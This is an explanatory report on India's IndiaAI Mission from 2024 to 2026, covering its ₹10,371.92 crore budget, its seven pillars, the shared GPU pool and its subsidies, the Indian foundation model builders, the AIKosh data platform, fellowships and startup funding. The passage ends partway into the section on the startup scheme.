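# The IndiaAI Mission: budget, pillars and implementation from 2024 to 2026

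## What the Cabinet approved in March 2024

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's national artificial intelligence programme. The Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. (A crore is 10 million.) The money funds seven components, which the government calls pillars, ranging from a shared pool of AI chips to university fellowships. The chips take by far the largest share. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the Mission.

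The Cabinet announcement on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, uses the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India" for the Mission. Making AI in India meant giving startups and researchers the computing power, data and money to build their own systems, which the government linked to "tech sovereignty". Making it work for India meant applying AI to problems that ministries and state departments would propose. The announcement also promised skilled jobs and a more competitive India. These aims are loose, and only one pillar has a numerical target, which is 10,000 or more GPUs.

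A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that developers most often use for training AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Neural networks, the software behind nearly all current AI, need an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. Most of these do not depend on each other's results, so a GPU can use its thousands of small arithmetic units to do many of them at the same time, while an ordinary processor works largely one step after another.

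### The working groups of 2023

Much of the plan came from seven working groups that MeitY had set up. Their members included academics, officials and company staff, some from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. The groups submitted a joint report in October 2023. Singal (2023), in *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre*, reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and IT, expected it to serve as a "guiding roadmap" for Indian AI. Five months later, in a statement in the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), Chandrasekhar called AI the "kinetic enabler" of the digital economy, a phrase from the first line of the groups' report.

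The Mission follows the roadmap only in part, though. The report that IndiaAI published has chapters on datasets, startup funding, skills and computing, and each of those became a pillar. Three other chapters did not:

- One planned three centres of excellence at universities, which the finance minister had already announced in the 2023–24 budget speech.
- Another designed a national data management office to set standards for government data.
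- The last proposed incentives for companies that design AI chips in India.

Conversely, the Mission has a pillar for safety but the report has no working group on it, possibly because MeitY's older National Program on AI already had a component for responsible AI.

The working group asked for much more computing capacity than the Cabinet approved. It wanted 14,500 GPUs for training and another 10,000 for inference. One large centre would hold 10,000 of the training GPUs, and four mid-sized centres and twelve small sites around the country would hold the rest. The whole system would draw 45 megawatts. The Cabinet set a target of 10,000 "or more" GPUs. That minimum is about two-fifths of the 24,500 the working group requested, and the announcement does not divide the GPUs between training and inference.

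The report's figures are hard to reconcile. Its opening summary recommends 3,000 petaflops of main computing capacity at five locations (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), while the computing chapter gives 58,000 petaflops for training across all its sites. This discrepancy is a reason not to treat 24,500 GPUs as a carefully settled estimate of what India needed.

### The seven pillars and their money

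The breakdown of the outlay comes from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 20 December 2024.

| Component | ₹ crore | Share of outlay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% |
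| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | **10,371.92** | **100%** |

*Compute Capacity* pays for the shared GPUs. It also covers an online marketplace where developers can find ready-trained models and AI services.

*The Innovation Centre* is for building foundation models in India. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks, such as translation or answering questions about crops. The Cabinet intended two kinds: large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and models for particular sectors. The Press Information Bureau called the centre a "leading academic institution" in its release, but later official documents mostly refer to a foundation models pillar, and the funding is for the models.

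*Startup Financing* is meant to support AI companies from the first idea to a product on the market. *FutureSkills* pays for more AI places in undergraduate, master's and doctoral programmes, and for laboratories in smaller cities that offer introductory courses in data and AI.

Under the *Application Development Initiative*, ministries, states and other public institutions describe problems, and the Mission supports teams that try to solve them with AI. The *Datasets Platform* is a single site where Indian startups and researchers can get non-personal data, much of it from government. *Safe & Trusted AI* covers tools for responsible AI, self-assessment checklists for developers, and governance guidelines.

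Compute, models and startup finance together take almost 82% of the outlay. Safety gets ₹20 crore over five years, about a fifth of what the government set aside for overheads. Writing guidelines costs far less than providing chips, so the funding gap exaggerates the difference in priority, but the safety budget is still too small to fund much original research.

The Mission's term is five years, which would end in March 2029 if counted from the approval. The ministry gives the FutureSkills pillar eight years of funding, according to *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the parliamentary committee that examines MeitY's budget. The report does not explain the extra three years, but they are probably there because doctoral students who start late in the Mission will still need stipends after it ends.

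### Who runs it

MeitY funds the Mission and answers to Parliament for it. Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company that the ministry set up under Section 8 of the Companies Act, carries out the work. The company began in 2001 as Media Lab Asia, a research venture with the MIT Media Lab, and took its present name in 2017. According to its *Organization Profile*, it recruits from government and the market and has seven "independent business divisions". The Cabinet gave the Mission to one of them, the IndiaAI Independent Business Division (the IndiaAI division).

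The word "independent" overstates the autonomy of this arrangement. In its own history, Digital India Corporation describes IndiaAI's sister division, the India Semiconductor Mission, as having "administrative and financial autonomy". It doesn't use that phrase for IndiaAI, which it lists as a knowledge portal from 2020.

The division's job advertisements are more informative about how it works. In February 2025 Digital India Corporation (2025) advertised for a general manager for finance who would draw up the division's annual budget, keep its books, run its payroll and pay out funds to the pillars. The manager would also send MeitY utilisation certificates, which account for how government grants were spent, and answer queries from the national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. So the division keeps its own accounts but depends on the ministry for its funds.

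Its staff are on temporary contracts. The finance post came with one month's notice and no claim to a permanent job. Digital India Corporation (2026) offered the same terms when it advertised for two human resources managers in May 2026, more than two years into the Mission. Such contracts let a temporary programme hire quickly from outside the civil service, but they also make it easier to lose people who know how the programme works.

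The Mission's leaders are serving civil servants with other senior jobs. In the most recent change, which the Mission announced on 5 June 2026, Saurabh Vijay became chief executive while also heading the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues Aadhaar identity numbers. Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer in the same change (Asianet Newsable, 2026). An earlier chief executive, Abhishek Singh, was also an additional secretary at MeitY and director general of the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency (NeGD, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*). Senior officials can help the Mission gain access to other ministries, but their other duties limit the time they can give it.

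Private companies take part mainly through computing. The government described the entire Mission as a public-private partnership, but the Cabinet text specifies one only for the compute pillar. In a second advertisement, from November 2025, Digital India Corporation (2025) sought a general manager for compute, who would report to the chief operating officer, write the tender documents, define what the private partner had to do, manage the bidding and hold suppliers to the service levels in their contracts. The division thus sets the terms and pays, and companies provide the machines. It is a little surprising that the post for the largest pillar was open twenty months after the approval, though the corporation may have been replacing someone.

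### How an outlay becomes spending

The ₹10,371.92 crore is a ceiling for the Mission's whole life. No account holds that sum, and MeitY has to ask for part of it every year. India's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and the money passes through several stages:

1. MeitY proposes a figure for the coming year.
2. The government's budget sets the *budget estimate*, which may be much lower than the proposal, and Parliament votes on it.
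3. Partway through the year the finance ministry looks at spending so far and sets a *revised estimate*.
4. After the year ends, the accounts show the *actual*, meaning the sum spent.

The third stage, revision, can raise or lower a scheme's funding substantially. MeitY told the Standing Committee that the finance ministry had cut its 2025–26 budget at this stage because several schemes, including the Mission, had spent too little in the first two quarters. A slow start can therefore reduce a scheme's funding for the rest of the year. Revision also raised the 2025–26 budget of the National Knowledge Network, which connects universities and government laboratories, from ₹0.25 crore to ₹665 crore.

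The IndiaAI division also cannot save grant money for later years. MeitY releases grants in instalments, close to when they are needed, and for schemes as large as the Mission, any grant money left at the end of the year goes back to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. The unspent part of the outlay stays within the approved ceiling, but the ministry must ask for it again in a later budget and may not get it. This matters for the Mission because its spending has fallen far behind its outlay.

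The committee's tables give spending as a percentage of the revised estimate, so a scheme whose budget was cut from ₹100 crore to ₹50 crore during the year would show 100% if it spent the full ₹50 crore, even though that was half its original budget.

### What experts made of it in March 2024

The specialists Businessworld interviewed that month mostly welcomed the plan but disagreed about what it was good for. Prashanth Kaddi, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte India, thought that shared GPUs would help startups build generative AI products, including some in Indian languages, and that public involvement would help bring them cheaply to a very large population.

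Meir Feder, a professor of electrical engineering at Tel Aviv University, called 10,000 GPUs "a nice number" for universities and startups but too few to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. Feder's approval depended on India building the chips into clusters. Training a large model requires many GPUs linked so closely that they behave almost like one machine, so the same number of chips scattered across data centres are much less useful for training. Feder also wanted the government to keep checking who received the resources, so that bureaucracy and politics did not get in the way.

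The number of chips the budget could buy depended on the model, which the government had not specified. *Businessworld* put Nvidia's A100 at around ₹12 lakh each and the newer H100 at around ₹50 lakh. At those prices, buying 10,000 A100s outright would cost ₹1,200 crore. The same number of H100s would cost ₹5,000 crore, more than the compute pillar's entire budget, even before buildings and electricity.

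Arjun Reddy, co-founder of the company HaiVE, thought the government had listened to scientists but too little to businesses, which mostly need inference, the capacity to run models for customers. His criticism is fairer to the announcement than to the advisers, since the computing working group had asked for 10,000 GPUs for inference.

Shreya Suri, a partner at the law firm IndusLaw, said it was unclear how the government would collect the "non-personal" data it promised under the datasets pillar, or what would count as non-personal, given how broadly India's data protection law defines personal data.

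## Shared GPUs and Indian AI models, 2024 to 2026

Private companies buy the GPUs in the Mission's shared pool and run them in data centres. When an approved user rents some, the Mission pays part of the bill. Buying the GPUs outright would probably have cost the government more than the compute pillar's whole budget, based on prices *Businessworld* quoted in 2024.

### How the renting works

MeitY invited the first bids on 16 August 2024 and closed the tender on 28 November with 19 bidders, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. Bidders quote a price per GPU hour (one GPU used for one hour), and the lowest bid for each type of chip is called the L1 price. Companies that MeitY approves to rent out GPUs at the agreed prices are called "empanelled" providers. In the early rounds, these providers were not guaranteed any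 customers, a weakness that the latest tender is meant to fix.

Users apply through an online portal. ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development* (2025) listed startups, academic researchers, government bodies and enterprises among the eligible users. Students have also received support. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the Bengaluru startup Sarvam, said in Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) that the government takes 40% off the computing bill for approved projects. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects.

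After three rounds of bidding, the average L1 price was nearly ₹115 per GPU hour, and the H100 cost around ₹140 (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The table applies the 40% discount to those prices and to two others that an official used to illustrate the scheme.

| Chip | L1 price per GPU hour | User pays | State pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
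| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹57 | ₹34 | ₹23 |
| Average | ₹115 | ₹69 | ₹46 |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹140 | ₹84 | ₹56 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹101 | ₹67 |

The government usually quotes a single rate of ₹65 an hour. The Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (February 2026) gives this figure without showing how it was calculated. A 40% discount on the average L1 price of ₹115 leaves ₹69, so ₹65 would require either a discount of about 43% or an average L1 price near ₹108. Officials most likely averaged the prices at a different date or weighted them by the number of chips of each type. The ₹65 rate is an average, and someone renting H100s would pay about ₹84.

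A startup that rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days is billed for 720,000 GPU hours (1,000 × 24 × 30). At ₹115 an hour, the full bill is ₹8.28 crore. If the startup pays the official rate of ₹65 an hour, its share is ₹4.68 crore and the government pays the remaining ₹3.60 crore.

These prices leave providers little room for profit. At ₹140 an hour, a company would have to rent out an H100 continuously for about four years to earn back its 2024 price of about ₹50 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), before paying for electricity, buildings or staff. Companies that buy thousands of chips probably pay less per chip, but idle GPUs are still expensive for them at these rates.

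### How many GPUs there are

The Cabinet set a target of 10,000 GPUs. In the first round of bidding, ten companies offered 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of Nvidia's newer H200s. A second round had raised the total to 34,333 by 30 May 2025 and added Nvidia's B200 chips. In February 2026 PIB put the pool at over 38,000, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said that another 20,000 would follow "in the coming weeks". In October an official said that more GPUs were still to come, but put the latest round at 10,000 rather than 20,000.

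All these totals come from winning bids. Business Standard described the first ten companies as empanelled "to procure and supply" their GPUs, so a company could be selected before it had the machines. PIB wrote that the 38,000 GPUs "have been made available", but this may only mean that users can apply for them at a set price. The number installed and running may be much lower.

The pool's GPUs belong to competing companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, and each company's chips are separate from the others', so they do not form a single machine. Meir Feder's 2024 warning about scattered chips applies here. The total of 38,000 GPUs roughly indicates how many small projects the pool could serve at once, but it is a poor guide to the largest model anyone could train on it.

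Sources differ on the number of providers. Business Standard counted 14 in October 2026, ten from the first round and four from the second. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, had told the Lok Sabha in August that there were 15, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The fifteenth may have joined in the third round. ETV Bharat named seven "new" companies in the second round, but some of them had probably won places in the first.

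### The government's own system

Alongside the rented pool, the Mission plans 3,000 GPUs of "sovereign" infrastructure, a target MeitY gave to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. By August 2026 the government had issued a purchase order for a system of around 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) at the National Informatics Centre's data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi.

The order's share of the 3,000-GPU target is unclear, because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. An H100 runs at roughly one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. If the 1.1 exaflops refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the system would equal about 1,100 H100s, a little over a third of the target. If it used newer, faster chips, it would need fewer of them.

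The Delhi system is also late if it is the "private cloud" that MeitY listed among its compute targets for the financial year that ended in March 2026.

### Choosing the model builders

The innovation centre started slowly but then moved fairly fast. In December 2024, nine months after the approval, MeitY was still holding consultations on how to build Indian models. In April 2025 it named Sarvam as the first startup it would support, and a month later it added three more. Two of these were Soket AI, which planned an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for defence, healthcare and education, and Gnani AI, which planned a 14-billion-parameter model for speech. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

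Vaishnaw wanted each team to aim for the top five in the world in its field. MeitY gave the parliamentary committee a less demanding goal of developing 15 to 20 models, including some with more than 100 billion parameters trained on the major Indian languages.

The government has since selected 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models, which handle text and are cheap enough to run for a narrow purpose such as answering questions in one industry. Twelve organisations are building the models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The newspaper calls all of these organisations startups, though they include Tech Mahindra, one of India's largest IT services companies.

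The builders keep the intellectual property in their models. This makes it easier for them to raise private money, but it also means that the public pays for much of the training without owning the result. In Sarvam's case, part of the support looks more like an investment than a grant, because the government may receive shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government was set to acquire 1–2% of the company in connection with the subsidised computing, through convertible instruments, which can later turn into shares. Sarvam was raising $300 million at the time, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

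### What they have released

Sarvam has gone furthest, releasing models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Kumar said the company trained the larger one from scratch on subsidised GPUs. Training from scratch matters to the Mission's aims because many companies instead adapt an existing foreign model, which is far cheaper but leaves them dependent on its developer.

BharatGen, a university-led group, has released several multilingual models. Gnani has a speech-to-speech model, which takes spoken input and produces spoken replies. By 9 November 2026, Soket had released EKA-1, and ZenteiQ had released Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B, whose names suggest two and five billion parameters.

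Avataar AI launched Varya, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, in June 2026. Most video generators start from random noise and clean it up over many steps, running the whole model each time. Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, said that Varya needs four steps instead of 50. The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) also reports his claims that Varya is 27 times faster and 27 times cheaper, and that ₹100 would buy 211 seconds of video. Going from 50 steps to four explains a speed-up of about 12 times, so the rest would have to come from something else, perhaps a smaller model. These are the company's own figures, which are difficult to judge without a named competitor, and they don't measure the quality of the videos.

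The Mission is on course for its target of 15 to 20 models, provided the remaining builders deliver. By November, the builders had released at least eight: Sarvam's two main models, Varya, EKA-1, the two Dhir models, Gnani's speech model and at least one from BharatGen. Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI were working on others due over the following 12 to 15 months, so the last would arrive in early 2028, a year before the five-year Mission ends. Sarvam's largest model, with 105 billion parameters, is the only one clearly above 100 billion.

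The quality of the models is much less certain than their number. PIB wrote in February that "many Indian models have been rated better" than leading international systems "across multiple parameters", but did not name a model, a test or a score. In November an unnamed official told Business Standard that some had reached up to 80% of the "capacity" of leading frontier models, the most capable in the world. The official did not name a test either, and such a percentage can understate the difference in error rates. For example, an Indian model that answered 72 of 100 questions correctly would have 80% of the score of a frontier model that answered 90 correctly, but it would make 28 mistakes instead of 10.

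Some of the builders' own plans suggest a wider gap than the official did. Sarvam is still working towards a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and work on biomolecules, tasks it considers beyond smaller models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a model of that size for anyone to download more than a year ago, in July 2025, although size is not the same as ability. *India AI Mission*, an analysis by the Indian think tank Takshashila, is probably closer to the truth than the official in placing the most advanced work on AI reasoning in American and Chinese laboratories. Takshashila sees India's approach as mostly about spreading AI through everyday services in many languages, and a model can be useful for that without being the world's best.

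### The ₹1,100 crore subsidy

Takshashila, writing about the 2026–27 budget presented in February 2026, also said that over 85% of the more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidy "disbursed" had gone to model builders, including Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket and Avataar. The word "disbursed" must be wrong, because the whole Mission had spent only about ₹276 crore by the end of December 2025 (₹19.24 crore in 2024–25 and ₹256.86 crore in the first nine months of 2025–26). Even if the Mission had spent its full revised estimate for 2025–26, its total by the end of March 2026 would have been only ₹819 crore.

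The sum makes sense as subsidy that the government had approved, which is what the news site ThePrint later counted. In a November 2026 opinion article, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals on the compute portal up to 8 October. Subsidies "committed" by then came to ₹1,275 crore, about 28% of the compute pillar's outlay. Model builders held ₹1,058 crore of this, or 83%, through 16 approvals. Government departments and public companies held another 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows held ₹10 crore in total, or 0.8%, and some of their grants were as small as ₹18.

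Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Venkatanarayanan, a digital policy researcher, accept that building models is a legitimate priority. They object to giving it most of the support while independent researchers and small companies struggle to get access, and to leaving the choice to committees. The percentages alone don't prove their case, because training a foundation model uses far more computing than a doctoral project, so any programme that funds both will spend most of its money on the models. The number of researchers who were turned away, or who never applied because the process was too difficult, would be better evidence. An ₹18 subsidy is still hard to defend, since the paperwork must have cost more than the grant.

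The subsidy figures also don't match the official figure for computing time. Prasada told the Lok Sabha in August that the 237 approved projects had 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU hours between them. Even at the full H100 price of ₹140 an hour, that time would cost only ₹130 crore, a tenth of the subsidy on ThePrint's count. New approvals between August and October can't explain the gap, because Takshashila's figure was already above ₹1,100 crore early in the year. Perhaps Prasada's figure leaves out the model builders, which would explain most of the gap. Until MeitY reconciles the two figures, neither is reliable for calculating what the Mission pays for an hour of computing.

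### Sarvam and the Chinese models

On 17 November 2026 Vivek Raghavan, another of Sarvam's founders, told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a "digital colony". He compared Indians' use of ChatGPT to the colonial cotton trade, saying that India had once exported raw cotton and imported cloth, and was now exporting data and importing intelligence. On the same day Sarvam opened Token Factory to developers and businesses, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The service charges customers to use AI models that run on GPUs in India. Its catalogue includes Sarvam's own model and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

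Sarvam drew an angry reaction online for selling access to its Chinese rivals' AI models. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) called the company the "poster child" of India's effort to build AI for its own languages and cultures. Some critics also asked whether a company with publicly subsidised GPUs should sell such access at all.

Kumar answered that Token Factory runs on GPUs that Sarvam had bought or rented privately, "without any government support", and that Sarvam had used the subsidised ones to train the 105-billion-parameter model. On 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, backed the company, telling reporters that the ministry saw no misuse, that AI companies need a way to earn money, and that several other startups had approached MeitY with similar services. The Mission would continue to support Sarvam's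 trillion-parameter model.

Krishnan based this conclusion on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience of the service, which is weaker evidence than an audit of what each GPU ran. But if Kumar's account is right, no subsidised GPU is serving a Chinese model. Subsidised GPUs for training can still free up Sarvam's own money for Token Factory, but almost any subsidy to a company with more than one product has this effect, and a rule against it would limit the Mission to supporting companies with only one product.

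Raghavan's own argument is harder to reconcile with the new service. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. When Sarvam runs them on Indian servers, customers' data can stay in the country, which addresses the export of data. But India still imports the intelligence, because Indian companies depend on Chinese laboratories to make the next version.

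Krishnan defended open-weight models on the first of these grounds and said that government departments use them too, so that data "does not leak out of the country". But earlier that month, officials had told Business Standard that the government might ask critical departments to stop using frontier models from non-Indian companies. If that becomes policy, MeitY will have to decide whether a Chinese model running on an Indian server counts as foreign.

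## Data, applications, skills, startup finance and safety, 2024 to 2026

The Mission's other five pillars share ₹3,734.50 crore, or 36% of the outlay, and more than half of that is for startup finance. In early 2026 MeitY gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology targets for each pillar over the whole Mission, and smaller ones for the financial year 2025–26. The ministry said it had already met "many" of the yearly targets, but didn't say which.

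### AIKosh and the curation units

Vaishnaw launched AIKosh, the Mission's online platform for datasets, models and related tools, on 6 March 2025. Sachdeva writes in *Accessing AI Data* that, until then, developers who wanted Indian data had to collect it from ministries, universities, hospitals and companies, then clean and check it themselves.

Individuals can download data from AIKosh, but only institutions, such as ministries, IIT Bombay and Sarvam, can supply it. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform* explains that each contributor chooses who gets access. Any registered user can download an "open" dataset. Users can find a "restricted" one but need the contributor's approval to download it, and only the contributor can download a "private" one. The official totals don't separate these categories, so the number a student could download today may be well below the total.

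The platform also has ready-made models, including text-to-speech models for Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada and Malayalam. FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* reports that developers can train and test models in the platform's online workspace.

The table combines Sachdeva's figures with those for February 2026 from PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026).

| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
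|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2025 | 300+ | 80+ | – | – |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

Between December and August, the number of datasets rose about 2.5 times, while downloads rose about 2.1 times. By August there were roughly two downloads per registered user and four per dataset or model. These numbers are small for a national platform, partly because many of the datasets are only a few months old.

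IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025* lists the Mission's hackathons, BharatGen and final-year student projects among AIKosh's users. Sachdeva writes that Sarvam also trained models on AIKosh data, but doesn't name a dataset, and admits that there is no evidence on how useful the content has been. Sachdeva suggests that the platform list the projects built on its data, which would provide some of that evidence.

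MeitY's target is to set up AI curation units in 50 ministries and departments, 30 of them by March 2026. It set no target for the number of datasets. The units are meant to turn ministries' records into data that developers can use, which typically means cleaning and labelling the records and removing personal details. The committee's report doesn't give the number of units set up. That number would be more informative than the dataset count, because a platform can grow quickly by adding files that were already public, while the units are meant to release data that ministries have never prepared for anyone else.

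The government is also looking for ways to share data that owners will not simply upload. In July 2026 Vaishnaw said the government might test "data trusts" at IIT Hyderabad. These would hold datasets for particular industries securely and set rules for their use. According to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026), the idea came from industry representatives. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported that Krishnan launched a handbook in October on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy. Neither is a dataset yet, but both address the personal data problem Shreya Suri raised in 2024.

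### Data or chips?

The datasets pillar gets ₹199.55 crore and the compute pillar about 23 times as much. Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, thinks this is the wrong way round. Sahdev's August opinion article, *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), applies a standard test for subsidies, whether the thing would happen without public money. Sahdev argues that competition between large companies makes computing cheaper every year and that a GPU is nearly worthless after about eight years, so a chip subsidy mostly provides computing power sooner.

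Indian-language data, on the other hand, is getting scarcer. Sahdev gives several reasons:

- Machine-written text is filling the web, and models that learn from it lose rare words and regional usage first.
- Much of India's knowledge exists only in the speech of old people, in villages where the young are switching to larger languages.
- Stricter data protection rules are making it more expensive to collect human material.

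Sahdev wants the government to pay people to record their languages, with their consent, and to keep the recordings publicly owned. The proposal also includes digitising court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes. Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, reportedly handled about 2.5 billion requests from other software in 2026. Sahdev sees those requests as a valuable record of how Indians use their languages, once the government has settled who owns them and what people have consented to.

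The companies that own the pool's GPUs take the loss as the chips age, which weakens the argument about ageing chips. If prices fall, new tenders can lower the subsidy per hour. Waiting for cheaper chips also hurts a startup that needs to train a model now, and falling prices don't necessarily mean smaller bills, because companies may train larger models. Sarvam, for example, finished a model with 105 billion parameters and went straight on to plan one with a trillion.

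The comparison of budgets also leaves out language data that the government pays for elsewhere. MeitY runs Bhashini as a separate programme, and Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, was promoting data collection by citizens in December 2026, according to webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026). Within the Mission, the foundation models pillar had its own 2025–26 target of gathering and labelling data in 12 languages.

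But Sahdev asks only that the government spend additional money on data, not that it stop subsidising computing, and this more modest proposal is convincing. Recording languages is more urgent because it becomes impossible once the last fluent speaker has died, whereas a startup can still rent a GPU next year. Twelve languages is also just over half of the 22 listed in India's constitution, and the languages most at risk are mostly not on that list. Moving 5% of the compute allocation, about ₹228 crore, would more than double the datasets budget. The Mission has underspent so heavily that it could probably pay for a large recording programme without cutting the compute allocation.

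### Applications for ministries

The Application Development Initiative finds its teams through open competitions. The first opened in August 2024 with 13 problems in healthcare, agriculture, governance, climate and disasters, and learning disabilities. It drew 900 applications in under seven weeks, according to MeitY. A second competition, run with the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, was for software to guide people through reporting a cybercrime on the national portal. It received 263 responses.

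The Mission's overall target is 25 applied AI projects. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reported that by August 2026 the Mission had launched 11 hackathons and challenges, which had produced 62 prototypes and 20 solutions in use at public institutions. If each deployed solution counts as an applied project, the pillar has reached 80% of its target with more than two years left. About one deployment for every three prototypes is also a respectable rate, since many hackathon projects never get past demonstration.

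It is hard to tell from the official figures whether the 20 solutions work. The figures don't include names, user numbers or test results, and "deployed" could mean anything from a pilot in one office to a national service.

EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) describes two government AI systems in more detail, without linking either to the Mission's 20. One uses acoustic sensors to detect elephants and other wildlife near railway lines. In February 2026 it was operating along 141 kilometres of the Northeast Frontier Railway, and the railways had awarded tenders for another 981 kilometres. The expansion suggests that the railways think the system works, but collision counts from before and after installation would be better evidence. The other is Samadhan Didi, a voice chatbot launched in May 2026 that works out which ministry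 should handle a citizen's complaint.

After the AI summit in February 2026, the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the central ministries, listed 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries and departments. MeitY has given no timetable for choosing among them. At ten deployments a year, roughly the pace since the first challenge, completing the list would take about 76 years, so most of them will need money and staff from the ministries themselves.

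### Students, labs and centres of excellence

FutureSkills is meant to support 8,000 B.Tech (undergraduate engineering) students, 5,000 M.Tech (master's) students and 500 doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. By late July 2026 it had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). That is 5% of the 13,500 places.

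The fellowships are also behind their yearly schedule. The 2025–26 target was 1,000 students (400 undergraduates, 500 postgraduates and 100 doctoral students), more than the programme had supported in total by the following July. PIB wrote in February that support "is being provided" to all 13,500, but the same document gives a count of just over 200 fellowships by July 2025, so the statement must describe the plan.

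Even if the Mission met its yearly numbers, it would miss its overall targets for undergraduates and postgraduates. FutureSkills has funding for eight years. At 400 undergraduates a year, it would reach 3,200 of the planned 8,000, and it would reach 4,000 of the planned 5,000 postgraduates. Only the doctoral target would be met at the planned rate, after five years. To reach its undergraduate goal, MeitY would have to award about 1,000 fellowships in each of the eight years, and more than two of those years have already passed.

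The awards are also unevenly spread, with students in Tamil Nadu holding 162 of them, almost a quarter. The state has many engineering colleges, so this may reflect where the eligible students are.

The labs teach more basic skills, such as labelling data and preparing it for AI. The Mission planned the first 27 with the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology, a government training body, at centres from Bikaner to Kohima. By July 2026 it had established 27, according to MeitY, and had approved another 543 at vocational training institutes and polytechnics, which would bring the total to the 570 targeted for the whole Mission. PIB had counted 31 labs in February, perhaps because it included some run with industry partners. On either count, the Mission was far short of the 120 labs it had planned for 2025–26.

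The 58 AI centres of excellence are a separate scheme and don't count towards the 570. The central government is setting them up with state governments and industry partners, and by August it had approved and started 22 of them in 13 states and union territories. They are also distinct from the three earlier national centres of excellence, for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, and from a fourth, for education, added in the 2025 budget.

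A partnership with Microsoft has a much larger target than the fellowships. Under an agreement signed in January 2025, the company aimed to train 500,000 people by 2026, including students, officials and women entrepreneurs, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). Training on that scale most likely means short courses, which can help people use AI at work but will not produce the researchers that the fellowships are for.

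### The startup scheme

Startup Financing is the least visible of the large pillars. It has ₹1,942.50 crore to support 1,050 AI and "deep tech" startups (companies built on difficult research or engineering). This is an average of ₹1.85 crore each, although a company at the idea stage would need far less than one that is expanding.

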